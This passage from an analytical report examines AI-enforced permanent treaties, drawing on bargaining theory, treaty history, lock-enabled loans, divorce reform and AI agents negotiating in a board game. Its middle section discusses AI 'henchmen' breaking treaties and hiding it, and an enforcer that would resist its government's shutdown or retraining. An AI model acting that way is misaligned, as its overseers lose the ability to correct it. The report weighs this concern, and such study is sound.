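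The same weakness affects any term that depends on outside facts. The hotel in the travel contract could write its description to get a higher rating from the AI model. The downstream state could tamper with the river gauges, or the upstream state could divert water above them. A proof about the gates would still be valid in either case, because it concerns only the recorded flow.

Hardware is another weak point, especially when a state has the machines on its territory. Remote checks on an Airlock depend on the processor reporting accurately. In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham defeated such protections on AMD and Intel processors with a device that cost about $50 and sat between the processor and its memory. Manufacturers can fix particular flaws, but a government with unlimited physical access to a machine has many more ways to attack it than a travel agency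 does.

Finally, a party might destroy the enforcer. Copies stored around the world would preserve the treaty and the AI system's understanding of it, but they would not replace a destroyed dam in time for the harvest. A downstream state that could bomb the gates and then keep control of the river could still escape the treaty.

But enforcement doesn't have to be perfect to make a treaty permanent. It only has to ensure that the downstream state would lose more than it gained by attacking the enforcer. That gain is 15 units a year while the state could win 35 by fighting, and would rise to 30 if it grew strong enough to win 50. The enforcer would therefore have to become harder to defeat as the excluded side grew stronger. An AI system might manage this if it kept improving its defences, but probably not if it never changed.

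### Loyalty to a government and loyalty to a treaty

The Black Hills case suggests that an AI system which simply obeys its government will keep a treaty only as long as the government wants it to. The more reliably the system follows orders, the less it adds to the credibility of the government's promise.

The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe makes a broader version of this argument. Companies and states act only through agents, so their promises are worth little unless those agents will carry them out. Suppose two AI companies agree to share their future profits so that neither has to cut corners on safety. One company then tells its AI system to do the best it can for shareholders. The system could earn money through a separate business and send it straight to the shareholders, keeping it out of the company's accounts. If the other company sued, the system might also corrupt the legal process.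 If the other company foresees this, it won't sign. O'Keefe proposes that both companies use only AI systems that obey the law and treat the agreement as binding, and that they let a neutral inspector check those systems.

*Treaty-Following AI* applies the idea to governments. It argues that loyal but lawless AI agents, which it calls "henchmen", would make treaties less reliable than they are with human officials. Officials sometimes refuse orders they find immoral, or leak them to the press. They may also fear foreign sanctions, prosecution, or the end of their careers if another party comes to power. AI agents would have much less reason to fear these consequences, and might be better at hiding what they had done. In experiments that support part of this argument, people behaved more dishonestly when they could delegate a task to a machine, and machines complied with requests to cheat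 much more often than human agents did.

An AI henchman might also break a treaty without an order because it judged that its government would benefit. Other states couldn't tell whether the government had ordered the breach and might assume it had, so even a government that meant to keep its word would struggle to convince them.

The proposed alternative is an agent that follows its government's instructions unless they would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, it would look for terms that might apply and interpret them, consulting other legal sources or the rulings of an agreed tribunal if the text was unclear. It would then estimate how likely the action was to be a breach, and refuse if the risk was above a limit that the treaty could set. If a minister ordered it to hold back the downstream state's water, it would refuse and might suggest a legal alternative.

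For AI agents meant to follow treaties, models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear is probably a more serious obstacle than a lack of legal skill. Researchers anonymously submitted AI-written arguments to the 2025 Jessup competition, in which law students argue an imaginary case before an international court, and the arguments received average to superior scores. The judges found them clear and well organised but weaker in their legal analysis. However, an agent inclined to please its government might interpret a treaty's terms in whatever way suited that government, and refuse only when a violation was obvious.

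The government could also get around the rule by giving the job to a different AI system or to soldiers. *Treaty-Following AI* leaves open whether the rule should cover only some government agents, all of them, or every agent in the country, and a narrow rule would be easy to avoid. The government could also retrain the agent or replace the treaty it was supposed to follow. The proposal deals well with an AI system that might cheat on its government's behalf, but less well with a government that has decided to cheat.

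To stop such a government, an AI system would have to refuse and also resist when its own government tried to switch it off or change its goals. AI developers are trying to prevent that kind of resistance. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic says Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

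Anthropic has not said what this implies for unbreakable promises, so what follows is an inference. A model trained on such principles might refuse to help break a treaty, but it would not fight its overseers if they then decided to replace it. Its refusal could make a breach slower and more visible, which might sometimes be enough to stop one, but it could not make a breach impossible. The constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models in the current phase of AI development, so it doesn't rule out a specialised enforcer later. But the reason behind it applies even more strongly to an AI system that controls weapons or a water supply. Patell and Guest likewise warn that making the behaviour of future AI systems permanent would mean giving up the ability to correct them, and that someone could use the same technique to lock in bad principles.

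The two governments might reduce the conflict by overseeing the enforcer jointly, so that it would accept correction or shutdown only when both ordered it. It would then obey its overseers while still letting them revise the agreement together but not alone. An Airlock could apply this rule without any AI judgment by requiring two digital signatures. But if one government believed that the enforcer had gone badly wrong, it would need the other's permission to turn it off, and the other might be benefiting from the fault. The arrangement would also fail if either government could take control of the machines by force.

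### What people can bind today

People can already make agreements that the parties themselves cannot break, provided that software holds whatever is at stake. Money and digital tokens are the clearest cases. The contracts that players negotiated in Wyse and colleagues' board game also worked because the game controlled all the chips. Whoever runs the ledger or the server can still change such agreements, and a court can order the winner to pay the money back.

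AI agents are close to being able to make unbreakable agreements about services, documents and accounts. Ciliberto and colleagues have released code and machine-checked proofs, but they have not yet measured whether people can write contracts that capture what they want, or whether agents can find the proofs quickly and cheaply enough. AI systems have become very good at formal proofs, so writing the contracts may be harder than finding the proofs.

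Two friendly states could probably automate a set of sluice gates with existing technology and make cheating difficult. They could not yet protect the gates from a government willing to use force. A binding agreement between great powers would also need a reliable way to read an AI system's goals, a way to rule out secret data centres, and guarantees that survive from one generation of AI to the next, none of which anyone has built. Forethought notes that rivals would have to sign before either knew who would win, when the means of enforcement would still be largely untested.

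## Would the parties choose to make a deal permanent?

Rivals who could bind themselves permanently would have a strong reason to do so, because being unable to enforce promises sometimes leads to war. Fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is nearly always a division that both would prefer to a war. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states so often fail to agree on such a division. One reason he gave is that they bluff about their strength and misjudge each other. Another is that even when a division suits both states now, they may foresee that one of them will later have no reason to respect it.

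### Wars that a binding promise would prevent

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out when a lack of binding promises leads to war. Suppose one state is growing stronger, and its rival is considering attacking now. To prevent the attack, the growing state has to offer its rival at least as much as the attack would win. It can hand over some of this now, but it can only promise the rest for later years, when it will be strong enough to break its promises. Powell finds that the states fight if the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what they would save by staying at peace.

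The states on the river would meet this condition if the downstream state grew quickly. Suppose they have no treaty, a fight would settle the division permanently, and each cares only about how much water it gets on average. A fight this year would leave the upstream state with 70 units a year and the downstream state with 10. A fight next year would leave them with 45 and 35. The downstream state's gain of 25 units is more than the 20 a fight would waste. If the upstream state attacks now, it gets 70 units every year. If it waits, it can get at most all 100 units this year and 65 in every later year, because the downstream state will then insist on 35. Attacking is therefore better for the upstream state if it values next year's water at more than about 86% of this year's.

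A binding promise removes the reason to attack. If the downstream state can commit to accepting 20 units a year forever, both states do better than by fighting now. This weakens the main objection to the argument's third premise, which is that parties able to bind themselves permanently would choose to do so. A party that expects to grow stronger has a reason to refuse, but its rival may attack before it does.

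If the same rise took thirty years, the upstream state could take most of the river in the meantime, so it would attack only if it discounted the future by less than about half a percent a year. Fast shifts in power are therefore more dangerous than slow ones, and advanced AI could make power shift much faster.

Powell thinks the same problem lies behind fights over things that nobody can divide, such as a holy site. Two states would both be better off tossing a coin for it, weighted to match their chances in a war, than fighting, but it would be hard to get the loser to hand it over.

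The start of the Second World War in Europe is one of Powell's main examples. Britain spent much of the 1930s unsure what would satisfy Hitler, and made larger and larger concessions. It went to war once it was fairly sure that he wanted more than it would ever concede. If uncertainty had been the whole problem, learning more about him should have made war less likely. In *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, Fearon cites the Allies' demand for unconditional surrender, from January 1943, as another war driven by a commitment problem. Civil wars also tend to continue long after each side has learned how strong the other is. Of 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years.

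An enforcer might not have prevented these wars, because Hitler would have had to accept one, and a ruler who expects to win has little reason to agree to that.

### From small agreements to permanent ones

*Freeing Thucydides* (2026) applies this reasoning to advanced AI. The title refers to the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. The essay came out of a discussion at a Forethought retreat. Its author calls it speculative and credits the central idea to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris.

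The essay predicts that competition for control of the future will end in one of two ways. One power may outgrow the rest. If none does and the outcome stays uncertain, every power would benefit from letting AI systems negotiate a settlement in which all of them give up their military force in exchange for whatever share they can get. Either way, a single institution would end up with all the force, and could keep it indefinitely because it would not die and would have no outside rivals.

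The powers might begin with a narrow agreement, perhaps on one kind of weapon, and add others later. The essay predicts that such agreements would spread and become permanent, possibly very fast. It argues that if there are terms everyone would accept, everyone would rather give up force for good than leave the balance open to challenge. The final terms would reflect how much force each side had when it negotiated. If the AI systems were loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, the leaders could also agree to dispossess everyone else.

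A permanent settlement has an advantage over a series of temporary ones because it lets both sides stop preparing for the next round. Forethought points out that parties who know a deal is about to expire may race for the strongest position at the renewal talks. But *Freeing Thucydides* discusses only briefly how parties might disagree about the future. A power that expects to grow faster than its rivals realise will want to delay a settlement. Small agreements might also make larger ones less urgent. Once two powers have limited their most dangerous weapons, they may find the remaining rivalry tolerable.

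American and Soviet leaders signed a series of arms treaties between 1963 and 1991, but the United States later withdrew from two of them, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles in 2019. Neither treaty had an enforcer, so the withdrawals are only weak evidence against the essay's prediction.

A reader of the essay objected that as the stakes rise, a power might find the risk of losing intolerable and start a war before reaching a deal. A power would be most tempted to do this if it expected very poor terms, and the terms it can expect depend on its chances of winning.

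### How the odds affect the terms

Forethought gives an example of two great powers in a contest where the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1. At even odds, both much prefer an equal split to the contest. But each would accept any share above 100 units over a contest, so both would also prefer a split of 9,800 to 200. Uncertainty about who will win makes an equal split acceptable to both powers, but they still have to bargain for it.

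The range of acceptable terms narrows as one side pulls ahead. To a power with probability *p* of winning, the contest is worth a guaranteed

10⁴ᵖ

units, because with logarithms to base 10, log 10,000 is 4 and log 1 is 0.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least its rival would accept | Units left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
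| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

With a 90% chance of winning, the leader would still take an equal split, because 5,000 is more than 3,981. Above about 92%, it would refuse an equal split. If it is nearly certain to win, it would accept only a deal that gives it almost everything.

These figures assume that the two powers agree about the odds, but both could still accept an equal split if they were somewhat overconfident. If each believed it had a 90% chance, they would want at least 7,962 units between them, so 5,000 each would satisfy both. If each believed it had a 95% chance, they would want at least 12,620 units, more than the 10,000 available.

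The figures also depend on each power caring far more about its first units than about later ones. If the odds were even, a government that valued every unit equally would gain nothing from an equal split, because the contest would bring it slightly more than 5,000 units on average. Most governments probably fear ruin too much to think this way. But someone whose goal was to create as many happy lives as possible might value the ten-thousandth unit as much as the first.

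Forethought concludes that two rival powers should sign early. News about the race could move the odds in either direction, but a move towards certainty reduces their gains from a deal by more than an equal move towards even odds increases them. Waiting therefore reduces those gains on average.

Early terms won't necessarily be equal, however, because the leader can gain by waiting. Suppose one power has an 80% chance of winning, and the two would split equally whatever was left to bargain over. The leader would get about 5,790 units today and its rival 4,210. Suppose also that news next year will either raise the leader's chance to 95% or lower it to 65%, with equal probability. The leader would then get about 8,150 units or 5,190, so waiting is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 6,500. For the rival, waiting is worth only a guaranteed 2,980. Both would do better to sign today for 6,700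 and 3,300 than to wait, but the rival has to accept less than 4,210 to persuade the leader to sign now.

### Rules for people who cannot predict their position

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made a more general argument about uncertainty in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Someone choosing how large a majority a new tax should require can't predict whether he will support or oppose the taxes proposed over the next fifty years. He therefore has a selfish reason to choose a rule that treats both sides reasonably well. Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan added in *The Reason of Rules* (1985) that the more general a rule is and the longer it will last, the harder it is to predict whom it will favour.

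If they are right, people who know that a deal will be permanent should choose more impartial terms than people who can renegotiate in five years. But this works only if time makes each party's position unpredictable. The upstream state will still be upstream in a thousand years, and a treaty that allots it 80 units by name will favour it for as long as the treaty lasts. A rule that divided the water by population would be different, because neither state could be sure which of them would have more people in a century. Forethought's great powers fall between these two cases, because each knows which country it is but not whether that country will win.

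The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 is a useful test because the parties knew roughly who was gaining strength. Exporting countries accepted quotas to keep the price up, and importing countries policed them. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, says that South American exporters such as Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance of the trade. Many African countries were rapidly expanding production and wanted a more flexible arrangement.

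The prospect of a long deal made neither group more impartial. They resolved the dispute by limiting the agreement's term and providing for renegotiation, and they changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Between the first agreement and the last, Brazil's share of the total quota fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. Brazil had wanted a permanent deal because it expected its share to fall, and the countries that expected to gain share refused. Unlike the downstream state in the earlier example, they could refuse safely, because Brazil was not going to attack them for growing more coffee.

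### Why permanent terms are harder to agree

In the case of coffee, a shorter term made agreement possible. It might do so in other cases too because, as Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the longer a deal will last, the more each side can gain by holding out for better terms.

His model has two stages. Two states first choose between two deals, each favouring a different state, and then have to keep to the deal they chose. They choose through a war of attrition, in which both go without an agreement until one accepts the deal it likes less.

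Suppose the better deal is worth 10 more a year than the worse one, and each year of delay costs each side 5. For a five-year deal, winning the standoff is worth 50. Neither side knows when the other will give in. In the symmetric equilibrium, where neither has a reason to change its strategy, each is indifferent between giving in now and holding out a little longer. Holding out for a year costs 5, which is 10% of 50, so each side must be giving in at a rate of 10% a year. The standoff ends when either side gives in, so it ends at a rate of 20% a year and lasts five years on average.

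For a 50-year deal, getting the better terms is worth 500. Each side gives in at a rate of only 1% a year, and the expected delay is 50 years. Neither side comes out ahead on average, because what it loses by waiting cancels what it expects to gain from better terms. Discounting shortens the wait but doesn't remove the problem. If both sides discount the future by 5% a year, getting the better terms is worth only 200 even in a permanent deal, and the expected delay is 20 years.

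Enforcement raises the stakes in the same way. If neither state expects the other to keep its word, the terms hardly matter, and neither has a reason to hold out for better ones. Fearon suggests that the "stronger" states expect an international regime to be, the harder they may find it to agree on its rules. A treaty that no party could break would be the extreme case.

Arms control in the Cold War fits this account fairly well. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused to allow inspections on its territory, and the United States did not negotiate very seriously. John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, wrote in 1955 that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this advantage without getting much in return. In the early 1960s, satellites began to let each side monitor the other's missiles. Serious talks followed.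 With the verification problem solved, the main obstacle to the 1972 agreements was disagreement over the terms, specifically which missiles to count and how many each side could have.

Fearon finds the same pattern in border disputes and currency agreements. Border settlements usually last a very long time, and states can spend decades failing to reach them, as Russia and Japan have over the Kuril Islands. Central banks that want to prop up a currency for a few weeks agree much faster. He offers these cases as illustrations, not a systematic test, and border disputes may be slow to settle for other reasons, such as national pride.

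The model's long delays are also not inevitable, because it has other equilibria in which one side gives in at once. Real states can propose compromises between the two extremes, and in models that allow this, states that know everything about each other typically agree immediately. Delay can return when states are unsure about each other, because a state that loses little by waiting may wait to prove it. In talks among several states, a stubborn government also has to worry that the others will go ahead without it. France and Germany used this threat against Britain in the 1980s by raising the possibility of creating their own free trade area.

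AI delegates might speed up negotiations by producing compromise offers with very little effort. *Freeing Thucydides* also describes an enforcer that could safely receive and check each side's private information. This would help most with governments that had something impressive to reveal. A government with a weakness to hide might refuse to take part, although its refusal would also tell the other side something.

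Delay is much riskier when a contest could end with one side losing almost everything. Putting Forethought's numbers into Fearon's model gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose the two great powers have even odds of winning a contest that is equally likely to end at any time, and each holds out for 60% of the resources when it could settle for 40%. In the symmetric equilibrium, there is about a 5% chance that one wins before they reach a deal. If each holds out for 90% when it could settle for 10%, the chance is about 32%. A faster contest doesn't change these figures, because it also makes each power give in sooner. Hard bargaining could therefore prevent a permanent deal between great powers, but they would be unlikely to bargain for 50 years.

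### How long states make treaties last

Governments limit the duration of most of their treaties. Koremenos examined a random sample of 234 treaties from 1925 to 2004, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found that more than half set a limited duration. According to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her book on the sample, the share was over 80% for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones. In the whole sample, 96% of treaties had some kind of flexibility, such as a limited term or a right to withdraw.

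Koremenos explains the limited terms mainly by uncertainty. A government can't foresee a collapse in the price of coffee, or how a complicated scheme will work in practice, and a short term limits the damage. Her earlier article, *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), tested this explanation. States used limited terms more when they faced more uncertainty and were more averse to risk, and less when limited terms were more burdensome. This complicates Brennan and Buchanan's argument. Uncertainty might make people choose impartial rules if they have to choose permanent ones, but states often respond to it by avoiding permanent rules.

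A short-term treaty can still be part of long-term cooperation. The United States and Taiwan signed four agreements on farm exports in about a decade, adjusting the goods and quantities as conditions changed. A permanent treaty, on the other hand, may commit its parties to very little. Koremenos notes that many of the human rights treaties the United States has ratified without an end date are so vague that they require little change in behaviour.

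States made all of these treaties with limited ability to commit, so the treaties are an imperfect guide to what states would do with an enforcer. Koremenos argues that the coffee exporters kept to their quotas because the term was short enough for compliance to be in everyone's interest. With an enforcer, Brazil might have secured a permanent share by offering the African countries more at the start. But enforcement would not have made the price of coffee easier to predict, and it would have made a mistake harder to escape. Most economic deals would therefore probably stay temporary even with an enforcer. Permanence should appeal most to rivals who fear an attack or a total defeat.

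Even an unequal deal about security can start with a limited term. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members from acquiring them. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to be permanent, but after long bargaining with countries that had no nuclear weapons, they accepted an initial term of 25 years. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, much as *Freeing Thucydides* would predict. But any member can withdraw on three months' notice, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003.

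## Who gains and who loses when enforcement gets stronger?

People who cannot make a believable promise to repay find it hard to borrow, even if they are honest. Stronger enforcement can therefore help the people whose promises it enforces. It can also trap them, and theory alone cannot show which effect is larger. The most useful evidence comes from solar loans, oil contracts, divorce law and a board game, and none of it involves perfect enforcement.

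### Loans with a remote lock

Lenders in rural Uganda seldom seize a defaulter's property, because finding and reselling it costs too much. *Digital Collateral* (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, 2021) tested a cheaper threat, which was to disable the property remotely. Fenix International sold small solar power systems on credit and could switch a system off when the customer stopped paying, and on again when payments resumed. Customers who had paid off their system could use it to secure a second loan of 300,000 Ugandan shillings (about $81) for school fees. The borrower paid a deposit of 50,000 shillings and then 3,000 a day for 100 days.

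In May 2019 the researchers sent a text message to 27,081 eligible customers, and 3,300 replied that they were interested. The researchers divided these 3,300 at random into four groups. The first group got an offer of a loan with the lock, and the second got an offer without it. The third got the offer with the lock but learned after accepting that Fenix would not use it. The fourth got no offer. The lock might put off people who expected to default, or it might give borrowers a stronger reason to pay, and the surprise in the third group let the researchers separate these two effects.

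After 200 days, 66% of borrowers who faced the lock had repaid in full, compared with 47% of those who did not. About two-thirds of the difference came from the lock giving borrowers a stronger reason to pay. The rest came from differences in who accepted the loan, though the evidence for that part is weaker.

The lock also raised the lender's average return from −6.9% a month to −3.7%. Fenix still lost money because, for the experiment, it lent larger sums than usual and accepted riskier customers. Under its normal rules, similar loans had earned 5.1% a month the year before. No company would keep offering the loan without a lock, so the borrowers' alternative to a locked loan was no loan.

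Households offered a loan kept more of their children in school than households that got no offer. In a household with three school-aged children, the offer raised enrolment from 88% to 91% and spending per child on schooling by about a quarter. The locked loans did at least as well on both measures as the loans without a lock. Six months later, the researchers found no sign that families had sold more of their possessions or become less able to cope with emergencies.

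The typical borrower with a lock went without solar power for 50 of the first 200 days. Some of this was probably by choice, since the contract let people skip days. Someone who paid every other day faced an interest rate of 64% a year, compared with 119% for someone who paid daily. Both rates are high, and the researchers did not measure what else families gave up to make their payments. All the borrowers had already repaid one loan, so the results may not apply to first-time borrowers.

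Gertler and colleagues also show that a harsher lock can leave people worse off overall. A lender can sell a cow it seizes, but switching off a borrower's light only improves the lender's chance of being repaid. Suppose 30 of 100 borrowers default under a mild lock, and each loses $10 worth of electricity. A harsher lock that cost each defaulter $50 and cut defaults to 20 would raise the total cost from $300 to $1,000. The extra repayments would only move money from borrowers to the lender, so the harsher lock would be worthwhile only if it made many more loans possible.

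American lenders have equipped more than two million vehicles with devices that can prevent the engine from starting. A borrower who can't drive to work may lose the wages needed to repay the loan, so disabling a car is much riskier than disabling a solar panel.

### Treaties that protect foreign investors

A government that wants foreign capital is in a similar position to a Ugandan borrower, because companies know that the state may demand better terms once the companies have built a mine or developed an oilfield. Investment treaties, the first of which West Germany and Pakistan signed in 1959, give companies some protection through international tribunals. Contracts for large projects often include a stabilisation clause, which freezes the law that applies to the project or makes the state pay for the effects of any change.

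These protections have not stopped governments from renegotiating. On 1 May 2006 Bolivia's president, Evo Morales, sent soldiers into the gas fields and gave foreign companies 180 days to accept new contracts. The companies signed, although treaties protected many of them. A year later Venezuela demanded majority stakes in its heavy-oil projects. Most companies agreed, but ConocoPhillips left, and in 2019 a tribunal awarded it about $8.7 billion. Venezuela has paid little of this, so the company has tried to collect from the sale of Citgo, an American refiner that Venezuela owns.

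Ecuador found it harder to avoid paying. When oil prices rose, it took half of companies' extra revenue in 2006 and 99% of it from 2007. The oil company Perenco brought a claim, and a tribunal held that the investment treaty allowed the 50% share but not the 99% share. Another tribunal ordered Ecuador to pay Occidental $1.77 billion for cancelling its contract. A review panel cut this to about $1 billion, which Ecuador paid. In the model of the river treaty, such awards raise the penalty for leaving. They matter most to a state that owns property abroad or needs to borrow again.

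Arbitrators have disagreed about how firmly a stabilisation clause binds a state. In 1977 an arbitrator held Libya to one after it nationalised the concessions of two American oil companies, and Libya settled by handing over oil worth $152 million. That same year Kuwait ended a 60-year concession held by another American company, Aminoil. The tribunal read a similar clause narrowly, reasoning that a state would not give up the right to nationalise for so long without saying so expressly, though Kuwait still had to pay compensation. Software that only carried out the wording could not have reached the tribunal's conclusion.

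Treaties may also discourage governments from trying to change terms or laws, and nobody can count the attempts they deter. In 2013 New Zealand decided to require plain packaging for tobacco, but it did not pass the law until Philip Morris had lost a treaty claim against Australia over the same policy. Since a rich country with good lawyers preferred to wait, some poorer countries have probably dropped similar plans.

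States may have gotten little in return. In 2021 the economists Josef Brada, Zdenek Drabek and Ichiro Iwasaki combined the results of dozens of studies and found that the average effect of investment treaties on foreign investment was close to zero. Some countries may still have benefited, but Brazil attracted a great deal of foreign investment without ratifying any of the investment treaties it signed in the 1990s.

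The legal scholar Andrew Guzman suggested in 1998 that poorer states sign anyway because a country that signs may win a factory from a neighbour that has not. Once both have signed, neither has an advantage, and both have given up bargaining power against the company. Some governments also seem to have misjudged what they were signing. The political scientist Lauge Poulsen and the economist Emma Aisbett found that many developing countries became cautious about new treaties only after a company brought a claim against them. Their experience is an example of the unforeseen losses that full commitment can impose, except that these governments failed to foresee the strength of the enforcement itself.

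### When leaving becomes easier

If strong enforcement hurts people who need to leave an agreement, making it easier to leave should help them, and changes in American divorce law offer a way to test this. Until the 1970s, most states granted a divorce only if the other spouse agreed or the person seeking it proved wrongdoing in court. California changed this with a law signed in 1969, and by 1985 another 35 states and Washington, DC, had also allowed divorce without the other spouse's consent. In effect, these laws replaced revision by consent with unilateral revision.

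In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (2006), Stevenson and Wolfers used the different dates of these reforms to estimate their effects. Over the twenty years after a reform, the suicide rate among women was on average 8% to 10% lower than it would otherwise have been, or about five fewer deaths a year per million women. Women aged 25 to 65 accounted for most of the fall. Stevenson and Wolfers found no clear change among men.

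Stevenson and Wolfers also used surveys from 1976 and 1985 that asked couples how they settled conflicts. The share of couples reporting violence by the husband in the past year fell by 1.7 percentage points in the reforming states and rose by 2.5 points elsewhere, a gap of about a third of the average rate. Divorce alone could not explain this, because the reforms reduced the married share of the population by only 1% to 2%. They argue that some husbands became less violent because their wives could now credibly threaten to leave, much as the downstream state gets more water by threatening to walk out.

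The data on violence are the most relevant to bargaining, but also the weakest. Thirty-one states had changed their laws by the time of the 1976 survey, so there is no proper measurement from before the reforms. The number of women killed by their partners fell by about 10%, but Stevenson and Wolfers acknowledge that the decline may have started before the laws changed.

The estimates for suicide are based on better data, but they show little change in the first six years and the largest fall after almost two decades, by which time something else could have caused it. When the economists allowed each state to follow its own trend, the estimates were too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

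California may also have too much influence on the results. In 1969 it reformed divorce, legalised abortion and changed how couples divided property. *The California Effect* (Hoehn-Velasco, Penglase and colleagues, 2024) re-examined four studies of such policies, including the one on suicide, and reports that the results weaken without California and in most cases stop being statistically significant. Stevenson and Wolfers had found that leaving out any single state made little difference, so this remains disputed.

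Even the effect on divorce is uncertain. Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025), in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence*, estimate that the reforms added about 0.3 divorces a year per 1,000 people for seven years, after which the rate fell below what it would have been without them. They suggest that the laws allowed a backlog of unhappy couples to divorce. But Lee and Solon (2011) found that such estimates are extremely sensitive to the statistical method. The bargaining argument doesn't depend heavily on the divorce rate, because a threat to leave can work even when few people carry it out.

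The reforms also took bargaining power from spouses who wanted to stay married. Before, a wife who had given up her career could refuse to divorce until her husband offered her a fair settlement. After the reforms, he could leave without her agreement, and she had to rely on whatever the court awarded. In later work, Stevenson found that newly married couples in states with unilateral divorce were about 10% less likely to have one spouse supporting the other through school. The likely reason is that the student could not make a binding promise to stay, and might graduate and leave before making up for the other's sacrifice.

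### AI agents with unequal positions

Wyse and colleagues tested contracts between AI agents in a board game, which is closer to the technology this report covers. On the unequal boards, where only one player could finish alone, automatic contracts helped the weaker player a great deal and the stronger player hardly at all.

The contracts seem to have raised scores mainly by enforcing promises. In a version of the game where players swapped chips on the spot, so neither had to trust a promise, the contracts raised the combined score across all boards only from 81% to 84% of the maximum. The rise was about four times as large when the players had to rely on promises.

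But the weaker player may have done well partly because the stronger one bargained badly. Only 6% of games with these contracts on unequal boards ended with both players scoring higher than they could have without any dealings. In about half of the contracts on those boards, each player agreed to pay for the same number of the other's squares, even though only one needed help. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models could not work out how a contract might open up a better route, and defaulted to even splits.

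The stronger player did better when the bargaining was simpler. One-sided deals were common in contracts about points for finishing. For the two Qwen models, only one player received anything on 74% of the unequal boards. Ultimatums worked well for the stronger player, which averaged 7.4 points ahead in contracts where it used one.

The stronger player also gained more when it had more information. In a test with GPT-4.1, its net gain from the contract was 12.9 points when the players could see each other's positions and 5.1 when they could not. The stronger player always made the opening move in the negotiation, which may also account for some of its advantage. A more capable model that knew how badly the other side needed a deal might therefore keep most of the gains that enforcement makes possible.

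The form of the contract also mattered. Some players kept their agreement in ordinary language, and another AI model decided at each move whether the agreement covered it. On boards where each player needed the other, both finished 46% of the time with these contracts, compared with 61% without any contract and 79% with the automatic ones. The contracts usually covered too few squares for both players to finish, but players who had one often saw no need for further trades. Bad rulings were not the cause, since the judge made only three errors in 1,155 approved moves.

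These were older models, and five of the six played each board only once under each type of contract. The game also ended after one round, and nobody could renegotiate. The experiment therefore shows that enforcement can help a weaker party get a deal, but not what happens to that party if conditions change while the deal is still in force.

The two players were also copies of one model, so they were evenly matched, which real parties often will not be. In Anthropic's trial markets, the stronger model got better prices for its clients. Sharp and colleagues expect gaps in ability to produce worse terms for the weaker party in deals between consumers and firms, and between richer and poorer firms. They add that a rich client could run many agents at once, and that people with few alternatives would depend most on whatever agent they had. These are arguments about the future, and there is little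 direct evidence for them so far.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* is more hopeful, arguing that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that lawyers and brokers now give mainly to the wealthy. Agents could compare the small print of different contracts, challenge unfair charges and organise joint complaints. But a platform can often block a customer's agent. A preliminary ruling in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity pointed towards requiring agents to have the platform's permission as well as the user's. If that becomes the rule, the stronger party will be able to decide whether the weaker one may be represented by an agent.

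Binding agreements would prolong the effects of a difference in skill between agents. Suppose the downstream state gets 2 fewer units of water a year because its agent was worse. If the states renegotiate after five years and it has an equally good agent by then, it loses 10 units in total. Under a permanent treaty, it loses 200 units over a century, however good its later agents are.

### What the weaker side would have had otherwise

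The loan experiment and the divorce studies looked at people at different stages of an agreement, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. The Ugandan customers were deciding whether to borrow, and the lock got them a loan that no company would otherwise have offered. Many of the people affected by divorce reform were already married and had little to gain from a stronger promise. One person can be in both positions at different times. A borrower may be glad of the lock in May, when school fees are due, and resent it in August.

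How much a party loses by breaking the agreement also matters. A Ugandan borrower who stopped paying lost some electricity and could get it back by paying again. An abused wife under the old laws could move out, but without a divorce she could not remarry or claim a share of the couple's property. The loan results therefore support limited penalties that both sides understand, but they are weak evidence for agreements that nobody can escape.

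It is harder to tell whether host states gained. Like the borrowers, they accepted stronger enforcement to attract capital, but much of the investment might have come anyway. If so, they gave up bargaining power for little additional investment.

A weaker party gains most from enforcement when the stronger party is the one that might break its promise. The dependent player in the board game needed its partner to pay for squares later, and the Sioux needed the United States to keep prospectors out of the Black Hills. Being able to leave the agreement was worth little to either of them. Enforcement does the most harm to a party whose main protection was its ability to leave.

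The downstream state could gain or lose from the automated gates, depending on what would have happened without them. Suppose neither state would have signed a treaty that the other could break. The downstream state would then have received 10 units of water a year for thirty years, and 35 a year after it grew strong. With the gates it receives 20 a year throughout, so it gains 300 units over the first thirty years and then loses 15 a year. Its total is higher with the gates until year fifty and lower after that. But if the two states would have signed and kept an ordinary treaty on the same terms, the gates bring the downstream state no extra water in the first thirty years. After that, it receives 25 units a year less than the 45 it could have renegotiated.

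## When should a binding agreement be open to revision, and how could that be built in?

A right to reopen the river treaty would spare the downstream state some of that loss, but it would also make the treaty less useful to the upstream state, which signed partly to stop arguing about the river. A good case for revision therefore needs a reason that would still hold if the change helped the other side. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several such reasons, and each calls for a different kind of clause.

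### New generations

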